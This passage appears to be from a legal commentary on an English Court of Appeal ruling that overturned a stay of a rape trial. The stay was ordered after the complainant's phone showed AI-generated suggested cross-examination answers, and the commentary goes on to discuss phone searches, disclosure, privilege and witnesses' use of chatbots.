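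The Recorder understandably took this as agreement that the trial had to end. But Lamb hedged, saying "I can see" and "perhaps", and may only have been acknowledging where the Recorder's finding seemed to lead. He did not expressly withdraw his written argument, though he did not return to it in the passage quoted on appeal.

The ruling does not make clear what Lamb conceded. The Recorder said that Lamb had been "at every stage conceding" what would not be appropriate in witness coaching. Read literally, this means Lamb conceded only what counts as improper preparation. A prosecutor can accept the ban on coaching and still argue that a jury can deal with a breach of it.

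The Court of Appeal referred to an "apparent concession" and said it made the Recorder's mistake understandable. Paul Jarvis KC, who replaced Lamb for the appeal, argued that if Lamb had conceded that AI coaching inevitably made a trial unfair, he had been wrong to do so and the Recorder had been wrong to accept it.

The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to answer a first-limb application by setting out possible countermeasures, such as an adjournment or particular directions to the jury. Lamb's oral response did not do this, and Lamb's written response had probably addressed countermeasures only in general terms. The Recorder therefore had a detailed argument for a stay but little help in testing it. Even with both sides' written arguments and a transcript of the hearing, the appeal judges could not tell which measures the Recorder had considered.

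### From a prohibition to an impossible trial

The Recorder gave his ruling orally, without a prepared written judgment. His reasoning, as far as the quoted passages show it, went like this:

1. The AI documents were evidence of coaching.
2. English law prohibits coaching, as *Momodou* says.
3. C had therefore received prohibited coaching.
4. Once that had happened, the Recorder could see no remedy.
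5. It was therefore impossible to give R a fair trial.

The first three steps adequately establish that C's preparation broke a rule. The fifth is a prediction about what a jury could do with C's evidence, and it does not follow from the breach. The fourth step had to connect the two, but the Recorder seems to have stated it without explaining it.

The ban in *Momodou* guards against the risk that coaching will change a witness's evidence, so a finding of coaching does not show that C's evidence changed. The judge therefore needed to explain why coaching justified a stay. That would mean deciding which of C's answers the documents might have affected and how much those answers mattered, then explaining why a jury that knew about the documents could not allow for their possible effect.

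The law on lost evidence treats whether the authorities did wrong and whether the trial can be fair as separate questions. Under *Ebrahim*, a court first asks whether the authorities breached a duty to keep a recording. If they did, the court must then consider whether to take the exceptional course of stopping the case. A defendant may still get a fair trial even if police wrongly wiped a relevant tape.

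*Momodou* takes the same approach to coaching. The Recorder quoted the end of paragraph 61, which says that witness training for criminal trials "is prohibited". But in paragraphs 54 and 55 the judges approved the decision to let that trial continue despite the training. The Recorder said he had read the case, so he presumably knew this. He could have tried to distinguish it, for example by noting that the jury at Harrow heard from many custody officers, only some of whom had attended the training, while his own jury had only C. That would have been a respectable argument for a stay, but it does not appear in the reasons the appeal judges quoted.

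The Recorder may have thought he had dealt with this by adopting Whitehouse's argument. He twice said he was ordering the stay for all the reasons Whitehouse had set out, and Whitehouse later told the appeal judges that the Recorder had considered what could be done and found that nothing would work. Busy trial judges often rule this way, and it is not improper in itself, but the ruling is hard to defend on appeal if the adopted argument never goes through the alternatives one by one.

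### "An attempt to pervert the course of justice"

The Recorder's remark that coaching might amount to this offence could sound, out of context, like an accusation against C.

When the Recorder said that coaching could "potentially" amount to a crime, he was explaining why coaching in general is wrong. He did not find that C had committed an offence. The offence requires intent, and he made no finding about what C intended. He also had not decided whether AI or a person did the coaching. C was a witness and faced no charge.

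The remark also had little to do with the question the Recorder had to answer, which under the first limb is only whether the defendant can have a fair trial. A nervous complainant who innocently learned a suggested answer could leave the jury with much the same problem as one who set out to cheat. Deliberate wrongdoing by a witness may, however, lead to a separate prosecution, and it gives the defence a strong argument that the jury should not believe that witness.

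## Why the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial

The Court of Appeal thought R could still have a fair trial, for two main reasons. C had described the night in a police interview and in texts to friends long before using AI. The suggested answers were also in writing, so a jury could compare them with what C said in court.

### How the prosecution could appeal

The prosecution cannot appeal against a not-guilty verdict just because it thinks the jury was wrong. But section 58 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* allows it to challenge some rulings that a judge makes before summing up to the jury. According to the Act's explanatory notes, these include rulings that formally end a case and rulings so damaging that the prosecution would drop the case if it could not appeal.

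To appeal, the prosecution needs permission, known as leave, from the trial judge or the Court of Appeal. Under the CPS's *Appeals* guidance, trial judges should not normally give it. A senior prosecutor must authorise any appeal, and often has only one night to decide.

The prosecution must also agree, no later than when it announces the appeal, that the defendant should be acquitted if it fails to get leave or abandons the appeal. A prosecutor who forgets to give this acquittal undertaking cannot appeal. The Act also requires the appeal judges to order an acquittal if they confirm the ruling.

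In C's case the prosecution risked little by giving the undertaking, because the stay would have ended the case anyway. The risk is greater after a ruling that only weakens the evidence, because the prosecution could otherwise continue with the evidence it has left.

Even a good legal argument may not be enough to get leave to appeal. The CPS cites a 2008 case, *R v A*, in which the Court of Appeal also considered whether another trial would be in the interests of justice. In that case, the evidence was weak and the offence did not merit prison. A rape allegation is much more likely to justify the cost of a second trial.

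The ruling has no effect while the appeal continues, and the trial judge decides whether the appeal is urgent. In *R v Monwar Hussain*, the Norwich case, the jury went home while the Court of Appeal considered the stay. The court reversed the stay on 16 April 2026, and the same jury was due back four days later to finish the trial. The Lewes trial could not resume this way once its jury had been discharged.

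Section 67 of the Act limits when the appeal judges may reverse a ruling. They must be satisfied of at least one of these things:

- the ruling was wrong in law;
- it involved an error of law or principle;
- it was not reasonable for the judge to make it.

The Court of Appeal judges cannot overturn a ruling as unreasonable just because they would have decided differently. The CPS advises prosecutors to consider challenging a ruling as unreasonable only in a few situations, such as when the judge ignored something material or relied on something immaterial.

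In *FGD*, the judges held that the Recorder "erred in concluding that R could not have a fair trial", or alternatively that the stay was not reasonable. They did not say which part of section 67 the first conclusion fell under, though they probably meant an error of principle. The alternative fits section 67 more clearly, because the Recorder apparently overlooked the age of C's main account, which was plainly material to whether a jury could assess it.

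### An account older than the AI documents

Nothing that a chatbot wrote later could change the words in C's recorded interview, which was C's evidence-in-chief, or in the texts.

This made the jury's task much smaller. Whitehouse had argued that nobody could separate C's own evidence from somebody else's. If the interview and the texts were free of AI influence, the jury would have to try to separate the two only in C's answers in cross-examination, and it would have the interview and the suggested answers to help.

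This reasoning has a weakness that the judges did not discuss. A jury decides whether to believe an interview partly by watching how the witness copes with questions about it. If prepared answers helped C to cope, they may have made the earlier account seem more reliable, even though it had not changed. R's complaint was about losing a fair test of C's account, and having an early recording of that account does not replace the test.

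The judges were cautious about the dates. They relied on "the information we have" and began their conclusion with "If this is right". Bristows leave out this condition and write that the judges held that the evidence-in-chief was uncontaminated by AI. *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), a Legal Futures news report for lawyers, also omits the condition.

The condition may not be hard to check. Police know when they interviewed C, and the files on the phone may show when someone created or saved the documents. If C had used AI before the interview, the judges' first reason would largely disappear, but nothing in their account suggests that C did.

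Even if AI did not influence C's interview, other things could have. The judges said that the interview took place shortly after C first complained to police, but they did not say how long after the night itself C complained. In the Norwich case, the complainant went to the police more than six months after the alleged rape and gave a recorded interview nearly two months after that. The Court of Appeal suggested reminding that jury of the delay and of the complainant's discussions with friends in the meantime.

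### Coaching that left a record

The judges' second reason was that witness training usually happens in private, and nobody can later find out exactly what the trainer said. But the Court of Appeal considered that everything the AI "coach" had given C was "fully recorded" and could go before the jury.

R was better placed in this respect than the defendants in *Momodou*, whose lawyers had no notes of what the custody officers discussed. R's barrister could put each suggested answer to C. A defendant whose accuser had practised with a friend would have nothing similar to use.

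But the record contained only the chatbot's output, and the judges had acknowledged earlier in the judgment that they did not know what C had typed. C's input could greatly change what a suggested answer means. For example, the suggested answer "Someone had to help me up the stairs" would repeat the witness's own account if the witness had typed "someone helped me up the stairs", but would be the chatbot's invention if the witness had typed "I don't remember the stairs".

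The record of the output may also have been incomplete, since the documents hint at an earlier exchange.

The judges assumed, for the appeal only, that AI had written the documents, so R's barrister can still ask C at the retrial whether a person helped. If a person did, the coaching would look much more like the closed-door training that worried the judges.

These gaps weaken the second reason but do not defeat it. The defence can question C about the missing prompts, and the jury can rely less on C's answers if it gets no satisfactory explanation. R would have a stronger complaint if nobody could recover the prompts and they had contained something useful to the defence, such as C admitting to a gap in memory. Nobody appears to have told the appeal judges that this had happened.

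### What the Recorder could have done instead

Jarvis, for the prosecution, gave the Court of Appeal a list of steps the Recorder could have taken. The judges could not tell which of these steps, if any, the Recorder had considered. They encouraged barristers on both sides to go through every possible remedy in future, so that the trial judge can rule on each one.

The mildest option was another adjournment. The defence had just received several pages of unexpected material in the middle of a trial. With more time, its lawyers could have investigated who wrote the documents and compared the 24 suggested answers with a transcript of C's evidence so far, but the delay would not have changed the fact that C had read those answers.

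The Recorder could also have discharged the jury and started again. The first jury had watched some of C's cross-examination without knowing about the documents, and might already have formed a view of C. A new jury could learn about the documents at the proper point, and R's barrister could plan the whole cross-examination around them, but C's answers would still be prepared.

In hindsight, this was probably the most practical choice for a judge who felt that the trial had gone badly wrong. The appeal led to much the same result, a fresh trial before a new jury, but months later.

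Jarvis suggested giving the jury copies of the documents and recalling C for further cross-examination. The appeal judges added that the two sides could instead agree a summary and present it to the jury as agreed facts, meaning facts that neither side disputes. Either way, the jury would learn that C had read suggested answers. Recalling C would let the defence ask what C had typed, when C had read the answers, and whether C had tried to learn them.

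The full documents would let jurors compare the exact wording, which matters if C repeated a distinctive phrase. But they also contain a several-page version of C's account and a remark about how "strong and consistent" it was. Jurors could take that remark as an independent opinion in C's favour. A summary would avoid this, but jurors could not compare the exact wording. R's lawyers might prefer the jury to see the questions and answers in full and only a description of the rest.

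The more drastic options were the exclusion of C's evidence and a submission of no case to answer. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the trial too unfair. Exclusion would have fully protected R from coached answers, but Whitehouse pointed out that the case would have ended without C's evidence, just as it would have with a stay.

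Excluding only part of C's evidence would not have been a good compromise either. If the judge had kept the interview and excluded C's answers in cross-examination, the jury would have heard C's accusation without hearing the defence challenge it.

The defence makes a submission of no case after the prosecution has presented its evidence. According to the CPS, a judge should accept it when no reasonable jury, properly directed, could convict on that evidence. Jarvis said there might be grounds for one, depending on what C said about the documents. C might, for instance, have admitted learning an answer on a crucial point without remembering whether it was true. Whitehouse replied that a successful submission would also have stopped the trial.

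He was right about the result, but the reply does little to justify the stay. A submission of no case can succeed only after the judge has heard C's explanation and found the evidence too weak. The Recorder stopped the case before hearing any such explanation from C in the witness box. If later questioning had ruined C's evidence, R could still have made a submission of no case, so there was less need to end the trial early. Jarvis had to show only that one remedy on the list, or a combination, would make the trial fair, not that every one would allow the case to continue.

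The most likely combination of measures was to show the jury the documents, question C about them, and have the judge give a strong direction on how to treat the evidence. Whitehouse said even the most robust direction would fail, because a jury still could not measure the documents' influence.

### The direction in Momodou

The appeal judges used the direction in *Momodou* as their model of a strong one. The jury in that case knew that officers had practised on an exercise very like the real events (Coltart, 2025). The trial judge told the jury, "There is no place for witness training in our country", and said that it was unlawful. In *FGD*, the Court of Appeal quoted both remarks, along with an earlier description of the judge's criticism as "stinging".

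The appeal judges in *Momodou* approved the refusal of a stay, explaining that a trial can almost always deal with even great difficulties for the defence. The jury hears about the problem through evidence or agreed facts. The barristers then argue about its importance, and the judge tells the jury to take it into account before deciding whether the prosecution has proved its case. The judges said experience showed that juries "lean over backwards" to prevent the prosecution from benefiting from unfairness.

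The verdicts are at least consistent with that confidence. The Court of Appeal recorded that the same jury acquitted three co-defendants of violent disorder and Momodou of arson, so it did not accept everything the prosecution alleged. But because jurors do not give reasons, nobody can say whether the judge's criticism of the training contributed to those acquittals.

A jury direction was also easier to rely on in *Momodou*. Several custody officers said Momodou was behind the security door, and cameras had filmed Limani during the disorder. If the jury distrusted one officer, it could look at the other evidence, whereas R's jury had only C's account and texts.

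A direction that merely condemns coaching also gives jurors no guidance on how to use the fact that something improper happened. Some might conclude that a witness who broke a rule must be lying, while others might decide that the witness seemed honest and ignore the coaching.

The Norwich appeal offers a better structure for such a direction. The trial judge drafted one about delays and missing witnesses, decided it was far too weak, and ordered a stay partly because he could not write a satisfactory one. The Court of Appeal, with Lady Justice May again giving the judgment, disagreed. It recommended that the judge list each way the defendant may have been at a disadvantage, then tell jurors that if they think any of these did, or may have, put him at a disadvantage, they should take that into account in his favour.

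On that model, a judge in C's case could remind the jury that C had a list of likely questions with suggested answers, that nobody knows what C typed, and that R may have lost the chance to hear C answer without preparation. The judge could explain that an honest witness may adopt someone else's words without noticing. The judge could also sensibly warn jurors that a fluent or confident answer may be inaccurate, given the evidence that rehearsal can make mistaken witnesses more persuasive.

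It is uncertain whether jurors could follow such a direction. The judges in *Momodou* relied on judicial experience, not measurement. The staged-theft experiment by Wells and colleagues did not test jurors who had seen the witness's preparation and been warned about it.

### Comparing one answer with an early interview

An invented example shows how much a jury could learn from the comparison. A complainant prepares for cross-examination with a document containing the predicted question, "You walked up the stairs by yourself, didn't you?" and the suggested answer, "No, I couldn't have managed the stairs without help." In court, the defence barrister asks that question and the complainant gives that answer, word for word.

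What the jury can make of this depends on what the complainant told police years earlier. The table gives three possibilities.

| Answer in the police interview | What the jury could infer | What the jury could not infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I was holding on to someone on the stairs because I kept falling." | The claim about needing help is older than the document, which may have supplied only the wording | That the claim is true, since the complainant could have been mistaken from the start |
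| "I don't remember the stairs at all." | The complainant now claims to know something they could not recall before, so the answer deserves little weight | That the complainant is lying, or that the document must be the source of the change |
| Nothing, because police never asked about the stairs | The wording probably came from the document | Whether the complainant would have said the same thing without it |

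The appeal judges' reasoning works well for the first two interviews. In the first, the coaching added nothing of substance, though the defence can still criticise the polished phrasing. In the second, the documents help the defence a great deal, because its barrister can show the jury the gap in the original account and the words that later filled it. The complainant might have an innocent explanation, such as a reminder from a friend, but the friend could also have contaminated the complainant's evidence.

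Whitehouse's argument is strongest for the third interview, because the jury has no earlier answer to compare with the new one. Defence barristers often ask about matters that police did not cover, so at least some of the 24 questions in C's case would probably have no earlier answer. If the prompts survived, they might settle whether such an answer was reliable. Without them, the jury would have to treat the answer as unreliable or decide the case on other evidence.

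The complainant might also depart from the document's suggested answer in court, for example by saying, "I think I walked up, but I'm not sure." If that might harm the prosecution, it would be some evidence that they were trying to speak from memory, at least about the stairs.

The appeal judges did not make this kind of comparison with C's own answers. They did not need to, because they were deciding whether a jury could make it fairly. But their conclusion would be more convincing if they had said how many of the suggested answers dealt with matters C had already covered in the interview.

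### Why lost CCTV footage led to a different result

Six weeks before *FGD*, the Court of Appeal ruled for the defendant in *R v HGF* and upheld a stay. The judges in *FGD* still cited that decision for the principle that a stay is an exceptional measure of last resort.

The case concerned an alleged sexual assault in a hotel room. According to the Court of Appeal, the defendant said in his emergency call, and again in his police interview, that lobby cameras would show the complainant behaving flirtatiously towards him earlier that evening. An officer at the interview promised to look at the footage, but the police never obtained it. By the time anyone asked the hotel about cameras, the recordings had apparently gone.

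The bedroom had no camera, and no independent witness saw what happened there. The prosecution still had the complainant's evidence, photographs of red marks on the complainant's neck, and an early complaint. As 25 Bedford Row point out, that other evidence could prove the case. The judges considered this irrelevant because the defendant had lost his main way of challenging the complainant's account.

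The prosecution could not suggest a direction that would make up for the loss. Its best proposal was to tell jurors they could infer from the man's requests that he believed the footage would support him. The judges replied that his belief mattered only if it was correct. To decide that, the jury would have to guess what the cameras had recorded.

The most important difference between the two cases is that R's jury would not have to guess what the AI documents contained. The defendant in *HGF* had less material for cross-examination because footage was lost, while the download gave R's barrister more. The police were also seriously at fault in *HGF*, but nobody suggested that police or prosecutors had arranged C's coaching.

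The contrast is only partial. The judges in *HGF* distinguished between two questions about missing evidence from earlier cases. Under *Ebrahim*, a court considers whether enough credible evidence remains to justify a conviction. Under *Ali v Crown Prosecution Service*, a 2007 appeal, it considers whether the missing item was important for assessing the complainant's credibility. Because *HGF* depended on credibility, the judges applied the *Ali* question and upheld the stay.

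R could have argued that *Ali* was the right guide here too, because C's credibility was central and R had lost C's unprepared response to difficult questions. The appeal judges' emphasis on the untouched interview is closer to the *Ebrahim* approach, because it concerns the evidence that remained. They did not discuss *Ali*, and their summary of Whitehouse's argument does not suggest that he relied on it.

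That argument was reasonable but would probably have failed. Witnesses often prepare in ways that nobody discovers, so a defendant cannot realistically expect completely spontaneous answers. R also had a substitute for the lost spontaneity, because a barrister who can show a jury the suggested answers has a powerful means of attacking credibility. The missing prompts are the closest parallel to the missing footage. If C had deleted them and they could have contained admissions, *HGF* would help R more.

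The rulings under appeal also differed in how fully they were reasoned. In *HGF*, the trial judge had explained why the footage mattered and why a direction would lead the jury to speculate. Under section 67, the appeal judges had to decide whether she was entitled to reach that view, and they found that she was. In *FGD*, the Recorder gave the Court of Appeal much less reasoning to uphold. The same decision would have been harder to reverse if the ruling had dealt with the interview, the documents and each possible remedy.

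Tainted witness evidence can sometimes justify a stay. LCCSA's *R v (1) OB (2) QK (3) SK (4) BK (2008)* (2008), a one-sentence digest, records that the Court of Appeal upheld a stay on murder and violent disorder charges because the main prosecution witnesses' evidence was tainted. The digest does not explain what tainted the evidence, so it is little help in deciding how serious coaching would have to be to justify a stay.

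*FGD* makes it harder to defend one recent stay, reported by Mountford Chambers, which was granted after a prosecution barrister had coached a complainant. A judge who thought that no jury direction could help would now need to explain why an early recording and a full description of the coaching were not enough. *FGD* would not affect the other ground for that stay, misconduct by the prosecution's own lawyer.

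### What a retrial can restore

When appeal judges reverse a ruling, the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* gives them three options. They may allow the old trial to resume, allow a fresh one, or acquit the defendant. They may acquit only if they think neither trial could be fair. In this case the judges thought a fair trial was possible, and the jury was gone, so a fresh trial was the obvious order.

The order did not guarantee a second trial. The CPS must keep its cases under review, and it would have to drop this one if the evidence no longer justified a prosecution. C would also have to give evidence about the night again and face questions about the documents.

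At a retrial, C will already have seen the suggested answers and may repeat them, either deliberately or because they now feel like C's own words. C has also been through part of a real cross-examination and knows some of the questions that R's barrister is likely to ask. Courts accept this second problem, which arises at most retrials.

*R v Sarwar*, the case of the accomplice with 48 police interviews, suggests that courts will also accept some loss of spontaneity. Soanes reports that the judges said the witness's credibility should be tested "in the witness box", but upheld the conviction because they considered it safe on the facts. But the improper interview fell short of outright coaching, so *Sarwar* offers only limited support for a retrial in C's case.

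R will have some new advantages at a retrial. The defence can compare C's new answers with the interview, the documents and the record of the first trial. If an answer has moved closer to the suggested wording, the barrister can show that to the jury. If C now admits uncertainty where the document supplied a firm answer, jurors may think C is being honest, or they may suspect that C has adapted to the criticism. They would need the rest of the evidence to decide which.

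The new trial judge can also reconsider how much the jury should see and whether any of C's evidence is too unfair to admit. R may still submit that there is no case to answer. The appeal judges decided only that C's use of AI did not make a fair trial impossible. A jury may still find C's evidence too unreliable to support a conviction.

No public source links a retrial outcome to *FGD*. Legal Futures reported the order for a new trial but no result. Section 71 of the 2003 Act restricts reporting of a prosecution appeal until the trial is over, to avoid prejudicing the next jury. In the Norwich case, the Court of Appeal withheld its judgment until the trial had ended and then published the defendant's name. The judgment in *FGD* was anonymised, so it could appear sooner.

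Some restrictions would remain after the trial ended. As the Court of Appeal explained in *HGF*, the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 protects the identity of a complainant in a sexual offence case for life, unless the protection is waived or lifted. Matching *FGD* to a local report of a rape verdict could reveal who C is, even if neither names C. A journalist who knows the result may therefore have to report it without mentioning the appeal.

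## Phone searches and chatbot records as evidence

The court learned of the AI documents only because the Recorder ordered a full download of C's phone. The appeal judges were uneasy about that order even though it produced the most important new material in the case. English law discourages police from routinely searching complainants' phones, and full downloads are supposed to be rare.

### When police may search a complainant's phone

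The leading case is *R v Bater-James* (2020), a Court of Appeal decision on when investigators should examine witnesses' phones. In C's case, the Court of Appeal summarised that decision as requiring police to have a good reason to look, known as a reasonable line of enquiry, and to keep the search proportionate.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* quotes Lord Justice Fulford on the first requirement. He ruled out "fanciful or inherently speculative searches" and said that investigators need "an identifiable basis" for looking, though not necessarily formal evidence. If a defendant says that the complainant sent him a friendly message the next morning, police have a reason to look for it, but saying only that there must be something useful on the phone is not enough.

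Parliament later set detailed rules in the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*, whose sections on phones took effect that November. Police can extract information from a phone that its user has handed over voluntarily. The officer must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that extracting it is necessary and proportionate. If the extraction might also obtain unrelated information, the officer must first consider other methods, and use one if it avoids that risk and is reasonably practicable.

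Police may not put undue pressure on the complainant to agree to a phone search. They must explain in writing what information they want, why they want it and how they will handle it. The notice must also tell the complainant that they may refuse, and that a refusal will not by itself end the investigation. If the complainant does refuse, the defence can still argue at trial that important material is missing.

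A statutory code of practice, *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022), advises police that a full extraction and review is "highly unlikely" to be justified in most cases. They should try the suspect's device first, and narrow any search of the complainant's phone by keyword or date. If they need only a few messages, screenshots may be enough. The code recommends against using compulsory powers on victims and witnesses but does not forbid it.

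Prosecutors also have the Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure* guide for cases where the complainant and the accused know each other, as C and R did. Phones matter more in such cases because they may contain relevant communications.

### Was the full download justified?

The Recorder had grounds for ordering some kind of search. C had chosen which screenshots of their whereabouts that evening to produce, so R's lawyers could fairly ask what C had left out, especially as they already doubted the police work on the phone material.

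It is less clear that these reasons justified downloading everything. Police could have started with the location data, photographs and messages from that evening, including those in C's cloud storage. The code's preference for screenshots did not oblige the defence to accept C's own, but an officer could have taken a complete set for the hours in dispute.

That narrower search would probably have missed the AI documents. C seems to have used AI years after the night in question, so a search limited to that date would not have found them. A keyword search might have found them, but nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone suspected, before the download, that C had used AI.

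The appeal judges acknowledged that the order had produced "highly relevant documents" bearing on the reliability of C's answers in cross-examination, but they were concerned about its "broad and intrusive scope". A search can be too wide and still find something important. Under the code, police are to decide what they reasonably believe from the information available at the time, so what a search finds cannot justify it afterwards.

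The judges did not rule on whether the order was lawful because neither side had raised that on appeal. Their judgment does not identify the power the Recorder used or record whether C agreed to the download. The 2022 Act leaves other legal powers to obtain information in place, so the Recorder may not have relied on it.

Under *Bater-James*, the popularity of chatbots would not be a good enough reason to request a complainant's chatbot history, though defence lawyers may now be tempted to ask for it in every case. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that there are "no standard enquiries which apply to cases or offence types". But a complainant who tells an officer "I practised my answers with an AI" has provided an identifiable basis for a request. Police could then ask for that conversation without searching the rest of the phone.

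### How a chatbot conversation reaches the defence

Copies of the same conversation may exist in several places, and investigators would have to obtain each in a different way.

| Copy | How investigators could get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A document or chat saved on the phone | Extraction with the complainant's agreement | It may contain only the chatbot's output |
| The chat history in the complainant's online account | The complainant opens the account and shows or exports the chat | The code on phone extraction gives no guidance on cloud storage |
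| The chatbot company's own records | A request to the company, or a court summons | The company may be abroad or may no longer have the records |

The difference between the first two rows could explain why the court had the AI documents but not C's prompts. The 2022 Act's power covers information stored on a device, but many chatbots store conversations online and use the phone mainly to display them. A download of the phone can therefore include a saved reply but not the conversation that produced it. It is unclear from the judgment whether anyone checked C's account.

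Prosecutors class a chatbot company as a third party. It has no duty under the main disclosure statute, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, to keep or reveal relevant material. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, police who think a third party has such material should tell it about the investigation and the need to preserve the material. If the company refuses to hand it over, the prosecution can ask the court for a witness summons. The court may grant one if the company is likely to be able to produce material evidence and a summons would be in the interests of justice.

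Several of the best-known chatbot companies are American, and an English summons may be hard to enforce against them. Investigators must still pursue reasonable lines of enquiry abroad. The manual cites a 2009 appeal, *R v Flook*, for the principle that prosecutors must take reasonable steps to get relevant material held outside the European Union but have no absolute obligation to disclose it.

Since January 2026, police who ask a third party for a victim's information have also had to take account of the *Victim information request code of practice* (2026). These requests should be a last resort, so police would normally need to consider asking the complainant for the conversation before asking the company.

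Once police have the conversation, the ordinary disclosure process applies. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Police decide whether the material is relevant, which means that it may have some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances.
2. If it is relevant but the prosecution does not expect to use it as evidence, a disclosure officer lists it on a schedule.
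3. The prosecutor applies the disclosure test and hands over anything that could weaken the prosecution case or help the defence.
4. The prosecutor keeps that decision under review as the case develops.

C's documents easily passed the test in the third step, because they gave the defence a reason to question C's answers. A conversation about trains to Lewes would not even be relevant. A harder example is a complainant's question such as "Is it normal to forget parts of an assault?" Nobody has coached this complainant, but the question may reveal a gap in their memory, and a prosecutor would probably have to disclose it. Police can sometimes black out personal details that have nothing to do with the case.

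In July 2026 the government agreed to let police and prosecutors use technology, including AI, to identify relevant material and material that may meet the disclosure test. Eddison-Cook (2026), in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, points out that this would officially allow some material to go through both stages without human review.

AI could help an officer find two documents like C's among thousands of files, but it could also miss them. The government rejected a proposal that prosecutors certify, in each Crown Court case, that any AI tool had been correctly configured and competently operated. It accepted only in principle that the defence should be able to propose search terms. That would help in a case like C's, where a defence lawyer could suggest searching for "cross-examination" or "suggested answers". Eddison-Cook notes that it is still unclear what defence lawyers can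 ask for, and from whom, if they suspect the software has missed something.

### Could privilege keep the conversation secret?

Legal professional privilege lets people keep certain communications from a court, however relevant they are. The appeal judges did not discuss it, and it probably would not have protected C's documents.

Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of giving or getting legal advice. A chatbot is not a lawyer, and English courts have been reluctant to extend the privilege to other advisers. In 2013, in a case brought by the insurer Prudential, the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to tax advice from accountants, even though the same advice from a lawyer would have been covered.

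The other form, litigation privilege, can cover communications with people who are not lawyers if their dominant purpose is to conduct litigation. C was preparing for a trial, but as a witness, and the parties were the Crown and R. A complainant who pasted a solicitor's advice into a chatbot would have a better claim to protect the advice itself, but sharing it with an outside company might have weakened that claim.

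A defendant who used a chatbot to prepare could make a stronger argument for the privilege than C could, because a defendant is a party to the case. Relying on that argument would still be unwise, since the court might decide that the conversation was not confidential or that the privilege does not cover private research with a chatbot.

### What prompts can prove

A court can learn a lot from the prompts given to a chatbot. In the *Gibson* case, a police officer used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement. The statement itself read like advocacy, and the prompts showed why. Dolan and Hill report that the officer told Copilot to make the statement meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guidelines, and gave the goal as "to achieve the highest sentence".

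The officer had given Copilot a transcript of the victim's interview, which also helped the prosecution because the judges could use it to check the facts that had influenced the sentence. The victim had described the offender's balaclava and a fear of being killed, and the judges were satisfied that Copilot had not invented either.

In C's case nobody could make that check, or establish what C had asked for. A full conversation might also have shown how C reacted to the suggestions. A witness might resist contamination by replying "No, I don't remember that, take it out", or go along with it by replying "That's better, make it sound more certain", and still end up with a similar-looking document on their phone. A prosecutor who has only the output should therefore try to get the rest of the conversation before deciding how serious the problem is.

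### C's privacy and R's defence

The Court of Appeal warned complainants in sexual cases that using AI "may open up further lines of enquiry" and expose their online activity to more intrusive investigation. One conversation about the evidence might give police a reason to look for others, and people often use the same chatbot account to ask about their health, work and relationships. Some of that material will concern friends or relatives who have nothing to do with the case.

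The judges added that complainants might put personal information into the public domain "in open AI", apparently meaning publicly available AI tools, not the company OpenAI. "Public domain" is probably too strong a term for an ordinary private chat, which other users cannot normally read. But the company that runs the chatbot has a copy, and how it may use that copy depends on its terms and the user's settings.

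The government acknowledged in *Public consultation on the code of practice for the extraction of information* (2022), a written statement to Parliament, that fear of intrusive searches "can deter victims from reporting offences" or from continuing to support an investigation.

R's interest in the documents was just as serious. R could have been convicted of rape on the evidence of one witness, and R's barrister had begun cross-examining C without knowing that C had a set of suggested answers. Without the documents, R had no obvious way to find out. The Home Office traces the current disclosure rules to miscarriages of justice caused partly by investigators or prosecutors not revealing material that could help the defence.

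The *Extraction of information from electronic devices* code describes a defendant's right to a fair trial as "absolute", whereas the right to privacy allows justified interference. If a fair trial depends on a conversation, embarrassment or distress is not enough reason to withhold it. But a fair trial rarely depends on everything in a phone. The best protection for both people would be a narrow search by an officer who knows what the defence disputes, followed by prompt disclosure of anything that passes the test.

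The Victims' Commissioner and the main victims' organisations do not appear to have commented publicly on the case. Most published commentary comes from law firms, and some of it, such as the Peters and Peters note, is written for civil litigators. The only clear defence reaction is the notice from Whitehouse's chambers, which predates the appeal ruling and does not discuss phone searches or privacy.

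### Why a complainant might ask a chatbot

C's only explanation was that they had wanted to prepare for court. The appeal judges said that people already use chatbots to prepare for job interviews, and a nervous witness could easily see cross-examination as similar.

Long waits give complainants more time to worry and to forget. C waited some years between police interview and trial, and the complainant in the Norwich case waited more than five. In its July 2026 paper, the Home Office acknowledged that Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts had concluded that money and greater efficiency would not be enough to reduce the delays.

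The people who support complainants during that time can't give them what the AI documents gave C. An independent sexual violence adviser (ISVA) offers practical and emotional support and can explain what happens in court. But under *Momodou* nobody may coach a witness, so an adviser who supplied likely questions and answers would put the complainant's evidence at risk. Prosecutors have to avoid the same subjects, but a chatbot may discuss them at any hour without warning the complainant that it shouldn't.

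A complainant's disclosures to an ISVA also have more legal protection. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that ISVA records count as counselling records under the January 2026 code. Police must start by presuming that a request for them is unnecessary and disproportionate, and can make one only if the information is likely to have "substantial probative value". Notes do not meet this test merely because they contain the victim's account of the offence.

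The code defines counselling as a service that offers psychological, therapeutic or emotional support to improve a victim's wellbeing. A chatbot designed for therapy might qualify, but a general-purpose one probably would not, even if its replies were sympathetic. The presumption applies to requests made to third parties, so it would not cover a transcript that police found on the complainant's own phone.

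## Rules on witnesses' use of AI

At the end of the *FGD* judgment, the Court of Appeal advised that all witnesses in criminal cases, whichever side calls them, should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. The court did not say who should discourage them, and it did not make the advice a rule.

### What the advice covers

The ban on coaching protects the content of a witness's evidence, but the judges' advice is not limited to that content. Read literally, it covers a witness who asks a chatbot whether they may sit down in the witness box, a question the Witness Service can answer with the courts' approval.

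The judges may not have meant to go that far. They gave the advice straight after repeating the ban on coaching, and their reason was that AI preparation "could run the risk of unfairness". It is not unfair for a witness to know that they may sit down. A narrower reading, that witnesses should not use AI on their evidence, fits that reason better and also fits *Momodou*, which encourages familiarisation.

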